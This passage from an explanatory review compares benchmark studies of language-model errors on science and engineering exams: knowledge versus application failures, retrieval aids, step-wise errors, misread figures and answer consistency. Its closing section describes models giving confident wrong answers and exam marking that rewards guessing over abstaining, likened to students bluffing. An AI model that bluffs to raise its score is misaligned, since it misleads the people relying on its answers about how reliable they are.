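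The models are also small and date from 2024. Without help, Llama scored 28.1% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, so they would probably gain less from such a list than an eight-billion-parameter model does.

### Questions that need more thinking

Li and colleagues also looked for questions where supplying facts should matter least. They combined ten science benchmarks into a set of 15,567 questions called SciReas. From these they picked 1,260 that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini had missed with little thinking and answered correctly with more. A model has the same stored facts in both runs, so the researchers inferred that these questions must depend on reasoning.

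A model can miss a question once and get it right the next time by luck, so this selection has the problem that the asked-again run is meant to solve. But luck can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 3.0 points higher with more thinking on the full set and 12.2 points higher on the selected questions. The selection is less successful at separating reasoning from knowledge, since more thinking also helps models recall facts. Still, human reviewers attributed 90% of the errors in a sample to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

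### The same knowledge in harder questions

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) kept the required knowledge fixed and made it harder to apply. They started with 7,340 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams on language and culture, technical trades, and professions such as law, accounting and medicine. GPT-5.4 sorted the questions by how much application they required. In 61% of them, the answer was the recalled fact or rule itself.

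The researchers then collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and used GPT-5.4 to classify each error by its main cause, based on the models' thinking. On the recall-only questions, 69.8% of the errors were knowledge failures and 21.1% were application failures. On questions that required some application, knowledge and application failures each made up roughly 40%. But these questions also covered different subjects, which might explain the difference.

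To remove that difference, the team wrote harder versions of existing questions. In one original question, an analyst recovers traces of a fire-starting liquid from burnt debris by sealing the debris in a container and hanging charcoal in the space above it. The task is to name the method. The answer is adsorption, because the charcoal captures the liquid's vapour on its surface.

A harder version describes the charcoal only as small black carbon-like granules, so the solver has to infer what they do. The hardest version adds a hot water bath and droplets under the lid, which suggest steam distillation, and a vial of solvent, which suggests solvent extraction. The answer is still adsorption, and all three versions rely on the same facts.

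GPT-5.5 wrote the new questions, and human reviewers checked them. Of the final 287 questions, 78 require the solver to judge whether one rule applies and 209 require a choice between competing rules. Thirty of the original questions have new versions of both types. Across these matched versions, application failures rose from 37.3% of the Korean models' errors on the originals to 60.0% and then 76.9%, while knowledge failures fell from 41.8% to 14.3%.

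Some increase was to be expected, because the team designed the new questions to make applying knowledge difficult and kept only those that GPT-5-nano, a weak model, got wrong. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 93.3% on both types of new question in the matched set. It may have had an advantage, because its developer also made the model that wrote the questions. The other seven models did worse on the competing-rule questions, but with only 30 matched sets, the difference was statistically significant for just one of them.

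### Supplying facts and then guidance

Kim and colleagues also gave each model all 287 questions under three conditions. The first was closed-book, the second added three relevant facts to the prompt, and the third added those facts plus statements about how such facts apply. GPT-5.4 wrote the added material without seeing the individual questions, so it could not tailor the text to them. The table shows average scores.

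| Models | Type of question | Closed-book | Facts given | Facts and guidance given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Korean models | One rule | 49.1% | 86.8% | 92.7% |
| Three Korean models | Competing rules | 37.0% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 | One rule | 70.5% | 92.9% | 96.8% |
| GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 | Competing rules | 64.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | One rule | 91.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
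| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Competing rules | 87.1% | 91.9% | 95.7% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together missed 13 one-rule questions, and the facts restored 12 of those marks. They also missed 54 competing-rule questions, where the facts restored 20 marks and the guidance another 16, leaving 18 lost. A few facts were therefore enough to fix almost every one-rule error but only about a third of the competing-rule errors.

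The gain from the guidance is harder to interpret, because guidance can come close to giving the answer. On the hardest fire question, the Korean model A.X K1 first chose the headspace method, which analyses the gas above a sample. Given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It chose the correct method, adsorption, only after the guidance nearly gave the answer by stating that capturing a substance on an adsorbent counts as adsorption, even if the analyst later transfers it to a solvent.

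### When facts correct an application failure

Kim and colleagues gave two of the Korean models the knowledge they needed to answer 702 of the original Korean questions. This corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had attributed to a wrongly recalled fact, and 75.9% and 78.9% of the errors in which the model had stated the right rule but misjudged its scope, conditions or exceptions. The second result is unexpected, because supplying a rule should not help much if the model already has it and misapplies it.

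The new questions gave a similar result. The three Korean models made 514 errors on them closed-book, and GPT-5.4 classified 370 of these as application failures. With three facts in the prompt, the total fell by 280, to 234. Only 144 of the original errors were not application failures, so the facts must have corrected at least 136 that were.

Knowing a rule includes knowing when it applies. A model may correctly recall the freezing-point formula but use it on a concentrated solution, where it is inaccurate. The model may not have recalled that the formula works only for dilute solutions, and adding that fact to the prompt could restore the mark. Someone reading the working would probably call this an application failure, though, because the formula was right.

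Chance probably contributed too. In the check on 702 questions, the researchers selected questions that models had missed and did not report asking those questions again without supplying the knowledge. The models might have answered some of them correctly on a second try anyway, especially the multiple-choice ones. That number is unknown, so 76–79% is an upper limit on the share that the knowledge itself corrected.

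These results make the labels less useful for deciding how to improve a model. An application label shows where the error appeared in the model's working, but a missing fact may still have caused it. The knowledge label is a better guide because supplying facts corrected most of the errors with that label, though the correction rate was only 6 to 15 points higher than for errors of scope.

Kim and colleagues' questions also differ from those on a university science exam. Of the 287 new questions, 105 are about language and culture and only 18 are about science and technology. Many of the others come from licensing exams, where the hard part is often deciding which rule or exception covers a case. A mechanics problem may similarly require choosing between formulas, but the solver then has to carry out a derivation, which these questions rarely require.

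### A formula sheet or a calculator

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) compared two aids familiar to students, using 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight. The textbook covers the heating and air pressure on vehicles travelling at more than about five times the speed of sound. A solver has to pick a formula valid at such speeds, insert the values and calculate. A grading model scores each solution out of 100 on eight criteria, giving the most weight to the choice of formula.

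In one condition, a Python interpreter did the arithmetic. In another, the prompt began with a one-page sheet of the 20 formulas the test used most often. The interpreter should help more if models mostly make arithmetic slips, and the sheet should help more if they mostly lack or fail to recall formulas.

| Model | Aid | Change in overall score | Answers within 1% of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | – | 52.4% |
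| GPT-5.2 | Calculator | +2.1 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Formula sheet | +2.3 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | – | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calculator | +2.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula sheet | +5.0 | 40.5% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that arithmetic explains only a small part of the lost marks and that choosing the wrong formula is the main problem. The calculator's small effect supports the claim about arithmetic. The claim about formulas is less certain because the formula sheet also had a small effect. The researchers estimate an uncertainty of 3–5 points in their overall scores, but they expect differences between conditions to be more reliable.

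The comparison also seems to have used only 42 problems, since all six percentages in the table's last column are multiples of 1/42. If so, each aid added only one to three correct answers. GPT-5.2 gained two from the calculator and one from the formula sheet, the opposite of what you would expect from the researchers' conclusion.

In a larger intervention, the team gave six models access to a searchable collection of 847 equations, each with the conditions under which it is valid. Each model regained between 18% and 27% of the points it had lost, so the equations were about as useful to the strong models as to the weak ones. Weaker models gained more points, but they also had more to regain. GPT-5.2 rose from 87.9 to 90.2, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 42.2 to 57.3. These gains may be inflated, because the collection drew partly on the textbook that supplied the problems.

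Missing knowledge probably matters most in specialised topics. GPT-5.2 averaged 93 points on Newtonian theory, which uses widely published formulas for the pressure on a surface. It averaged 12 on viscous interaction, where a thick layer of slowed air changes the pressure around the vehicle. Zheng and colleagues note that few sources outside specialist references cover viscous interaction. Both topics come from the same textbook, so a model's overall score on a course can hide a large gap in one chapter.

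One of GPT-5.2's errors shows why a wrong formula is hard to classify. The model had to prove that certain forces on a vehicle stop depending on its speed at very high speeds. It used a theory that works at moderate supersonic speeds but breaks down at hypersonic ones, and its algebra was otherwise sound. The model might not have known that limit, or it might have known it and failed to check. A formula sheet listing the limit could prevent the error in either case, so a restored mark would not show which explanation was correct.

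### Web search on engineering questions

Outside a controlled experiment, a model has to find the facts it needs with a search engine or in a set of documents. In *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, measured how much web search helps models answer engineering questions. 94 specialists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover 35 areas of power engineering. Web search improved multiple-choice scores by only 2–4%, and accuracy was about 27 points lower when models had to write their own answers.

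EPRI's slide deck *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives scores for four models, with harder questions weighted more heavily.

| Model | Multiple choice, closed-book | Multiple choice with search | Written answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

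Search restored a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's lost marks and almost none of the other models'. The models may still have lacked facts they needed, because a search can miss the right page. EPRI Journal also warns that an average gain can hide errors caused by irrelevant or misleading sources. If search corrects five answers and spoils four, the score rises by only one. EPRI's experiment therefore shows how little web search helped in practice, but is weaker evidence of how much the correct facts would have helped.

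The models could search in both of the last two columns, so a lack of sources can't explain the drop of 21 to 36 points between them. Losing the answer options probably explains much of the drop. Some of it may also come from differences in the questions, because only a subset of the multiple-choice questions became written ones (EPRI, 2026). On expert-level questions, the top models scored between 46% and 71%.

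### A course textbook and older models

Retrieval helped much more in a test on an undergraduate biomechanics course. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Build AI Assistants using Large Language Models and Agents*, gave three open-weight models 100 true-or-false questions about forces and motion in the human body. The models' best closed-book scores were between 63% and 70%; guessing would give 50%. The researchers then added the ten most relevant short passages from the course textbook to the prompt for each question, and accuracy rose markedly for all three models. Their answers also became more consistent. Qwen-2.5-32B gave the same answer in all three attempts on 97% of the questions, up from 88% at best without the textbook.

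This result probably differs from EPRI's for several reasons. The biomechanics models were older and weaker, so they had more to gain. Their source also suited the exam much better, because the lecture notes followed the same textbook. A web search for a power systems question may find nothing as close to what the examiner had in mind.

*Impact of retrieval augmented generation and large language model complexity* (Tyndall, Gayheart and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo did better on exams when they could consult the textbook. The study is weaker evidence about science courses because the textbook was on Pacific Studies and the models themselves wrote the exam questions from it. The scores measured how similar the answers were to reference text, which favours a model that can copy phrases from the book.

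Yan and colleagues' closed-book runs suggest that a better prompt could have recovered some marks without a textbook. In one example, a model had to judge whether quasi-static equilibrium, in which forces balance at every moment, is a good assumption for running. It is not, because a runner's body constantly accelerates. The model answered "true" to a generic prompt and "false" when the prompt called it a biomechanics question. Across all 100 questions, Llama-70B's score rose from 62% with the generic prompt to 70% with one that asked it to think carefully and answer professionally. The more specific prompt contained no new facts about biomechanics, so retrieval may help partly by indicating the question's subject.

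## Which errors dominate when experts read the working

Someone has to read the working to find where a solution first went wrong, because giving the model a fact can only show whether that fact restores a lost mark. Researchers have read the working for university coursework, engineering problems and an earth science exam, and the most common error differs among the three.

### Coursework problems, one step at a time

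Gao and colleagues released Classroom Final Exam, or CFE-Bench, in February 2026. Its 449 problems cover more than 20 science and engineering subjects and come from homework and exams that university instructors had used repeatedly. Each problem comes with an instructor's solution, and 144 of the problems include a figure.

Long worked answers are hard to compare with an answer key, so CFE-Bench marks the values of named variables. If a problem asks for a pressure and a flow rate, the grader checks each value separately, and the problem counts as solved only if both are right. Models typically scored five to seven points higher on single variables than on whole problems, so requiring every value to be right explains only a small part of the lost marks.

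The best model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.5%. On the text-only problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 53% and GPT-5.2 51%. Current models would probably do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored far above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the engineering tasks in *PLE*.

To find out why strong models failed, the researchers looked at the problems that Gemini 3 Flash could not solve. A language model split each instructor's solution into steps, each a sub-question with its answer, and people checked the result. The solutions averaged about eleven steps.

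The researchers then tested each step separately. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the original problem, the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the next sub-question, and repeated this eight times. On the text-only problems, it typically got 80–90% of these steps right, even though it had failed every problem as a whole.

These results are compatible if small chances of error add up over a long solution. If errors are independent and a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it would get all eleven steps right 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). At 80% per step, it would do so 9% of the time.

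However, an average of about 90% could also come from a model that gets ten steps right and the eleventh wrong in every solution, which works out to 91%. The error might well be due to a missing fact, and taking more care over the other ten steps would not help.

Solution length gives a rough way to tell the two patterns apart. If errors accumulated at a steady rate per step, the failed problems should have longer solutions than the solved ones, by a rough calculation about two steps longer. On the text-only problems, the instructors' solutions averaged 10.9 steps where Gemini 3 Flash failed and about 10.6 where it succeeded, which is too small a difference for steady accumulation to be the main explanation. The difference was larger on problems with figures, where the solutions averaged about 12.4 steps for failures and 11.0 for successes.

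### What one supplied answer can repair

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash part of the instructor's solution, either as sub-questions alone or as sub-questions with answers, and asked for the final answer. Including the answers helped a lot, especially for steps in the middle of a solution. One step with its answer helped almost as much as a series of sub-questions without answers.

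This fits the researchers' view that the main difficulty is producing intermediate results and carrying them forward, at least for steps that involve algebra or arithmetic. But some steps consist of recalling a fact, and the recovered marks don't distinguish between supplying a fact, such as water's freezing-point constant, and supplying the result of a hard integral.

Bare sub-questions can't supply a missing fact, so their weak effect doesn't settle the matter either. The experiment would be much more informative if it reported the gains from supplied facts and supplied calculations separately. A step near the end of a solution may also reveal most of the answer.

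The answer keys may also contain errors. Instructors had used the problems in real courses, and the people who checked the steps were also supposed to confirm each answer, but there is no known outside audit of the rejected answers like the Yale team's audit of physics benchmarks. A wrong value in an instructor's solution would look like a step that the model always fails, so errors in the answer keys may account for some of the 40% of problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed.

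### The same problem fifteen times

Repeating a problem with different numbers is a better way to tell a gap in knowledge from a slip. A model that doesn't know the formula should fail every version, while one that makes occasional slips should fail only some.

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built on this principle. Engineers wrote 150 templates covering chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that chooses realistic values, writes a question and calculates every intermediate result along with the answer. Each produced 15 problems, for a total of 2,250. In the October 2026 edition of the study, eleven models answered each problem once, without tools or retrieval.

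The answer keys are more reliable than most. Three specialists reviewed every template and solved one version of each by hand before seeing the program's solution. Their results agreed with the program's to within 1% in 459 of 504 comparisons. The reviewers also rejected all 20 deliberately faulty templates that the team had hidden among the real ones.

The table shows seven of the eleven models. The last column gives the share of correct answers in which a checking program flagged at least one written calculation as wrong.

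| Model | Score on final answers | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Right answers with a flagged calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 73.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 14.7% |

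The best models have similar final scores, but consistency varies widely. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, solved every version of only 31% of the templates, but no model failed all 15 versions of more than five templates. In 58 templates, every version requires the same derivation, and the least consistent model solved some but not all versions of 59% of these. It could evidently carry out those derivations, so a missing formula is a poor explanation for most of its failures.

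Failed recall is harder to rule out, because a model might recall a weakly stored formula on one attempt and not on the next. The errors also cluster, with gpt-oss-20b solving some templates reliably and failing repeatedly on others. It solved every version of 31% of the templates, compared with the roughly 4% expected if its errors had fallen at random across all the problems.

EngTrace also requires less recall than many closed-book exams. For example, one question about the viscosity of a gas includes the formula and the value of every quantity in it. Gaps in a model's knowledge are unlikely to cause errors on a question like that.

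On these problems, longer solutions went with more errors. Across all the models, each additional intermediate result was associated with about a fifth higher odds of a wrong answer. The association was statistically clear for only three individual models, and problems with long solutions may also be harder for other reasons.

### What engineers found in 137 wrong answers

The team then asked specialists to read 137 wrong answers from four models. Three engineers from the relevant branch read each answer without knowing which model had written it. They worked through a fixed list of possible errors, from the most fundamental to the least, and stopped at the first that applied:

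- an invented value or equation
- a wrong setup or assumption
- a wrong formula or principle
- a unit error
- a wrong sign or direction
- a wrong calculation.

The engineers counted an answer as a calculation error only if everything before the calculation was right. If a solution used the wrong formula and also multiplied wrongly, they classified it as a formula error. Because this rule lowers the count of calculation errors, a high share of them is more convincing.

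The table gives the label that at least two of the three readers chose. "Conceptual" combines the first three errors on the list, following Gull and colleagues.

| Model | Answers read | Calculation | Conceptual | Sign | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 28 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
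| Total | 137 | 87 | 39 | 4 | 7 |

Calculation errors make up 64% of the total and conceptual errors 28%. But 57 of the 87 calculation errors came from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, which answered without thinking first because thinking was off by default. The split was much closer for the two models that did think, which made 30 calculation errors and 23 conceptual ones.

When the team turned thinking on, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 85.2% to 96.9% and Gemma 4 26B's from 87.2% to 94.2%. Thinking probably removed many of the slips, but the engineers read only the answers written without it, so the mix of remaining errors is unknown. The finding that slips dominate is therefore strongest for models that answer without thinking first, and people don't usually run a model that way on a difficult problem.

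Shares of errors also don't show how many errors each model made. Claude Sonnet 5 gave about 20 readable wrong answers to the 2,250 problems, and gpt-oss-20b gave about 335. Applying the engineers' proportions to these totals suggests that gpt-oss-20b made about 12 times as many calculation errors as Claude Sonnet 5, but almost 30 times as many conceptual ones. The second figure is very approximate because it is based on only five of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, but it suggests that a stronger model can have a higher share of slips mainly because it makes so few conceptual errors.

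Conceptual errors were more common on harder problems. They accounted for 8% of the engineers' individual judgements on easy problems, 33% on intermediate ones and 34% on advanced ones. Wrong formulas in particular rose at each level, from 3% to 17% to 28%.

### Equations, a calculator and rounding

Two further experiments partly check the engineers' labels. In one, the prompt included the governing equations for 135 of the templates. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 81.0% to 87.8%, partly because fewer of its answers ran out of space. The scores of GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 changed by less than two points, which could easily be chance. Only gpt-oss-20b, which had made the most conceptual errors, clearly benefited, as we would expect if the labels were accurate.

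In the other experiment, GPT-5.4 mini's score stayed at about 86% when it had access to a Python interpreter, which seems to contradict the labels that classed most of its wrong answers as miscalculations. The likely reason is that it called the interpreter on only 18% of the problems. With thinking turned on and no interpreter, it scored 96.4% on the same set. Offering a model an optional calculator is therefore a weak test of how many marks it loses to arithmetic.

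With thinking on, the five best models lost only 231 points over 11,250 answers, and almost half of those had little to do with engineering. They lost 71 points for responses with no readable final answer and another 38 for answers within 0.2% of the correct value on questions that prescribed how many digits to give. These rounding errors aren't evidence that a model misunderstands the subject, though they do matter on an exam that asks for three decimal places.

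### Wrong steps behind right answers

A correct final answer can follow from working that contains errors. Gull and colleagues used a program that redid each written calculation from the numbers printed in it. The program flagged a wrong result in the working of 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers. Engineers reviewed 189 flags from several models and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

The rates don't rank the models' arithmetic fairly, because Qwen3-235B wrote out about ten checkable calculations per response and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote out about three. Qwen3-235B therefore had more chances to make a visible error, but this can't explain the whole difference, since its rate was almost 40 times as high.

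A misstated rule is harder to detect than a wrong number. The researchers took 60 correct solutions and changed a rule, criterion or formula in each without changing any digits. In one, the task was to calculate the flow in an open channel. This requires the hydraulic radius R, which is the cross-sectional area A divided by the wetted perimeter P. The altered solution stated

R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m

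The area (6.48) and perimeter (7.5) are right, but the formula is inverted. Programs that checked the arithmetic and the final answer missed all 60 of these changes. The researchers also tried four language models as graders, and the best caught 22.

Models seldom stated a false rule on their own, at least on these problems. In a separate set of 300 responses from five other models, engineers found 178 wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer, and 175 of them were calculation slips. The altered solutions therefore show how poorly graders detect a false rule, but they are little evidence of how often models state one.

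### Misread figures

All of EngTrace's problems are text-only, so the models it tested could not lose marks by misreading a diagram. That error matters much more on exams with figures, and it accounted for all of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on the new concept inventory about frames of reference.

*ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (Ga and Chang, 2025) shows how large the effect can be on a school-leaving exam. The researchers took the earth science paper that Korean students sat in November 2024 and gave it to three models in three formats. It has 20 multiple-choice questions with five options each, many of them based on maps, graphs or diagrams. The table shows the marks out of 50, where random guessing would earn 10 on average.

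| Model | Whole pages as images | One question per image | Typed text with separate figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 28 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 9 | 10 |

Changing the format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 20 marks, although the science stayed the same. When given whole pages, the models sometimes answered a question that was not on the exam paper. GPT-4o treated a question about a galaxy's spectrum as one about a meteorite's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook the melting curve of a rock for that of rock salt. These models date from 2025 or earlier. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison by giving newer models school exam questions both in ordinary form and as images only.

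Ga and Chang then classified the 36 wrong answers from the most favourable format, which used typed text and separate figures. If an answer contained two errors, each error counted as half.

| Main error | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: misreading a graph, table or diagram | 15.5 | 43% |
| Reasoning: a false premise or a faulty inference | 9 | 25% |
| Knowledge: a false fact, or general knowledge used in place of the figure | 6 | 17% |
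| Conceptual: applying the wrong principle, or misunderstanding a result | 5.5 | 15% |

Some of the perception errors are simple misreadings. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash read a latitude of 45° on a graph as 60°. Typing out the question removed the risk of misreading its words, but the model still had to read the graph.

On one question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to use a graph that showed whether rising rock would cross its melting curve. Both relied instead on the general fact that rising rock can melt as the pressure falls, which is correct but doesn't show whether the rock in this question melted. Outright false facts were rarer. In one case, GPT-4o placed the extinction of the fusulinids, a group of marine organisms, at the end of the Ordovician period, almost 200 million years too early.

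The 43% is probably too high for errors in vision alone. It includes 6.5 errors in which a model failed to grasp what a diagram meant. On one question, Gemini 2.5 Flash did not recognise that brighter clouds in a visible-light satellite image are thicker. Someone can see the image clearly and still not know this, so the error is at least partly a failure of knowledge. Without these 6.5 errors, the share of perception errors falls to 25%.

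Labelling an error as perceptual also doesn't show that the model would have got the mark if it had read the figure correctly. This is especially doubtful for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored close to chance. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which earned 34 marks and made perception errors in four of its six wrong answers, although six answers is a very small sample.

Scores are also lower on university problems that include figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on CFE-Bench imply that it solved about 48% of the problems with figures, compared with 65% of those without. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, because the instructors' solutions to the ones with figures were about one step longer.

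### Why the error shares can't be combined

The kinds of error a study can find depend on its list of categories, so averaging these studies wouldn't reliably show what share of all errors are slips. The next table compares where the same error would fall in two of the lists.

| Error | EngTrace | Korean earth science exam |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a number on a graph | No category | Perception |
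| Multiplying two numbers wrongly | Calculation | No category |
| Bringing in an invented fact | Conceptual | Knowledge |
| Choosing the wrong principle | Conceptual | Conceptual |

Neither study has a category for the other's most common error, so neither result can confirm or refute the other. The omission is reasonable for EngTrace, which has no figures.

The word "conceptual" also means different things in different studies. In EngTrace, conceptual errors include invented constants, badly framed problems and wrong formulas. A wrong formula can reflect a failure of knowledge or of application, so EngTrace's 28% for conceptual errors mixes the two. Ga and Chang use the word only for cases where the model read the figure correctly but misused or misunderstood a scientific idea.

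The studies also differed in who labelled the errors. Three engineers independently read each EngTrace answer and agreed closely. For the Korean exam, a researcher developed the categories with help from Gemini, whose own errors were among those studied, and a colleague checked the result. In *KLEAR*, GPT-5.4 labelled the errors.

Even a single error can fit several labels. The EngTrace question about viscosity concerns sulfur hexafluoride at 430 K and supplies the formula

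μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(MT) / (σ²Ω)

where M is the molar mass, 146.06 g/mol, T is the temperature, σ is the diameter of a molecule, 5.128 Å (ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre), and Ω is a correction factor, 1.1895. The answer is 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s.

Qwen3-235B answered 6.76 × 10⁻⁵. The numbers in its working show that it converted the molar mass to kilograms and the diameter to metres. Converting to SI units is usually good practice, but the constant in this formula assumes grams and ångströms. With the converted values, the final division should have given 6.76 × 10¹³, which is absurd for a gas. The model wrote the right digits but an exponent of −5, which made the answer look far more plausible.

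A program that checks arithmetic would flag the division, so the mistake looks like an arithmetic slip. An engineer following EngTrace's list would reach the unit error first and stop there. The unit error is a knowledge failure if the model didn't know which units the constant requires, and an application failure if it did. A calculator would have corrected the division, but the answer would still have been wrong because of the units.

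## Whether a high score predicts factual reliability

An exam score combines three things that matter separately to anyone relying on a model's answers: how often the model is right, how consistently it is right, and whether it indicates when it lacks an answer. A score of 98% means the model lost few marks for any reason, but it doesn't by itself justify the same level of trust in the model's next factual statement.

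Under ordinary marking, three models can each average 80% over several attempts at the same 100-question exam and still differ in reliability. Model A answers the same 80 questions correctly every time and says it doesn't know the other 20. Model B answers those 80 correctly but gives confident wrong answers to the other 20. Model C gets each question right on four attempts out of five, so any of its answers might be wrong.

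### Right once or right every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. When k is 1, both equal mean accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Model A's pass^4 is 80%, while Model C's is about 41% (0.8⁴).

Examiners estimate both measures from a fixed number of attempts. If a model gets c of n attempts right, then

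pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and is zero if k is larger than n.

If a model gets a question right on five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and every choice includes at least three right answers, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices have four right answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

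| Right answers in six attempts | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

Six attempts give only a rough estimate for any one question. A model whose true chance of success is five in six would answer the question correctly four times in a row 48% of the time, not 33%. These errors average out over hundreds of questions.

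### Easy tasks, sixteen attempts

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, applies these measures to 544 tasks that people typically solve in a minute or two. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each model attempted every task six times without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, with four attempts at each task in a family.

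| Model and effort setting | One attempt | Same task four times | Whole family, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, xhigh | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 90.9% | 84.4% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

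The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8% on whole families. Most of the drop occurs because failing any one of a family's four tasks fails the whole family. Inconsistent answers to the same question explain little of it, since repeating the same task four times lowered the models' average only from 96.9% to 95.5%.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of errors clustering on a few tasks. If its errors at xhigh effort had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 attempts right on only 70% of tasks (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so on 92.4%, because it failed about 11 of the 544 tasks almost every time and hardly ever failed the others.

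When this model was wrong on such tasks, three more attempts would seldom have produced the right answer, so asking again is a poor way to check its answers. Similarly, GPT-5.2 answered the drone question incorrectly in all 30 attempts. However, a model may also fail a task every time because the task is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, and Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that a few such flawed tasks may remain.

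Answers vary more when the model thinks less. GPT-6.2 Astra's 74.3% at low effort is a score for whole families of tasks. On single tasks, it had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four attempts and a 90.7% chance of being right all four times. It therefore missed about one task in ten at least once, although it got most of those tasks right on another attempt.

### What carries over to science exams

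These figures probably don't apply directly to a physics exam, because the tasks are elementary and 58% include an image. A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to misread pictures. The team also kept only tasks that at least one of several older models had failed, so the set overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. This selection affects current models less, because 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the team finished collecting tasks.

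On mathematical and rule-following tasks, the best models were much more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on whole families and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5%. But these tasks are short, and a long engineering problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. On EngTrace, even the model that scored 98.8% on final answers solved all 15 versions of only 90% of the templates.

The effect of thinking probably carries over beyond exams. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's whole-family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks barely changed. An exam score from a high-effort run is therefore weak evidence of how consistently the same model calculates at low effort.

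In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one in the prompt, or accepted a false premise. Ordinary exams rarely penalise this habit because the familiar solution to a standard problem is usually right. The habit may also carry over to other uses.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

A model's consistency doesn't show whether it will guess or abstain when it lacks an answer. Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score even if the chance of being right is one in a thousand.

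In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare hallucination to students bluffing in an exam. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know".

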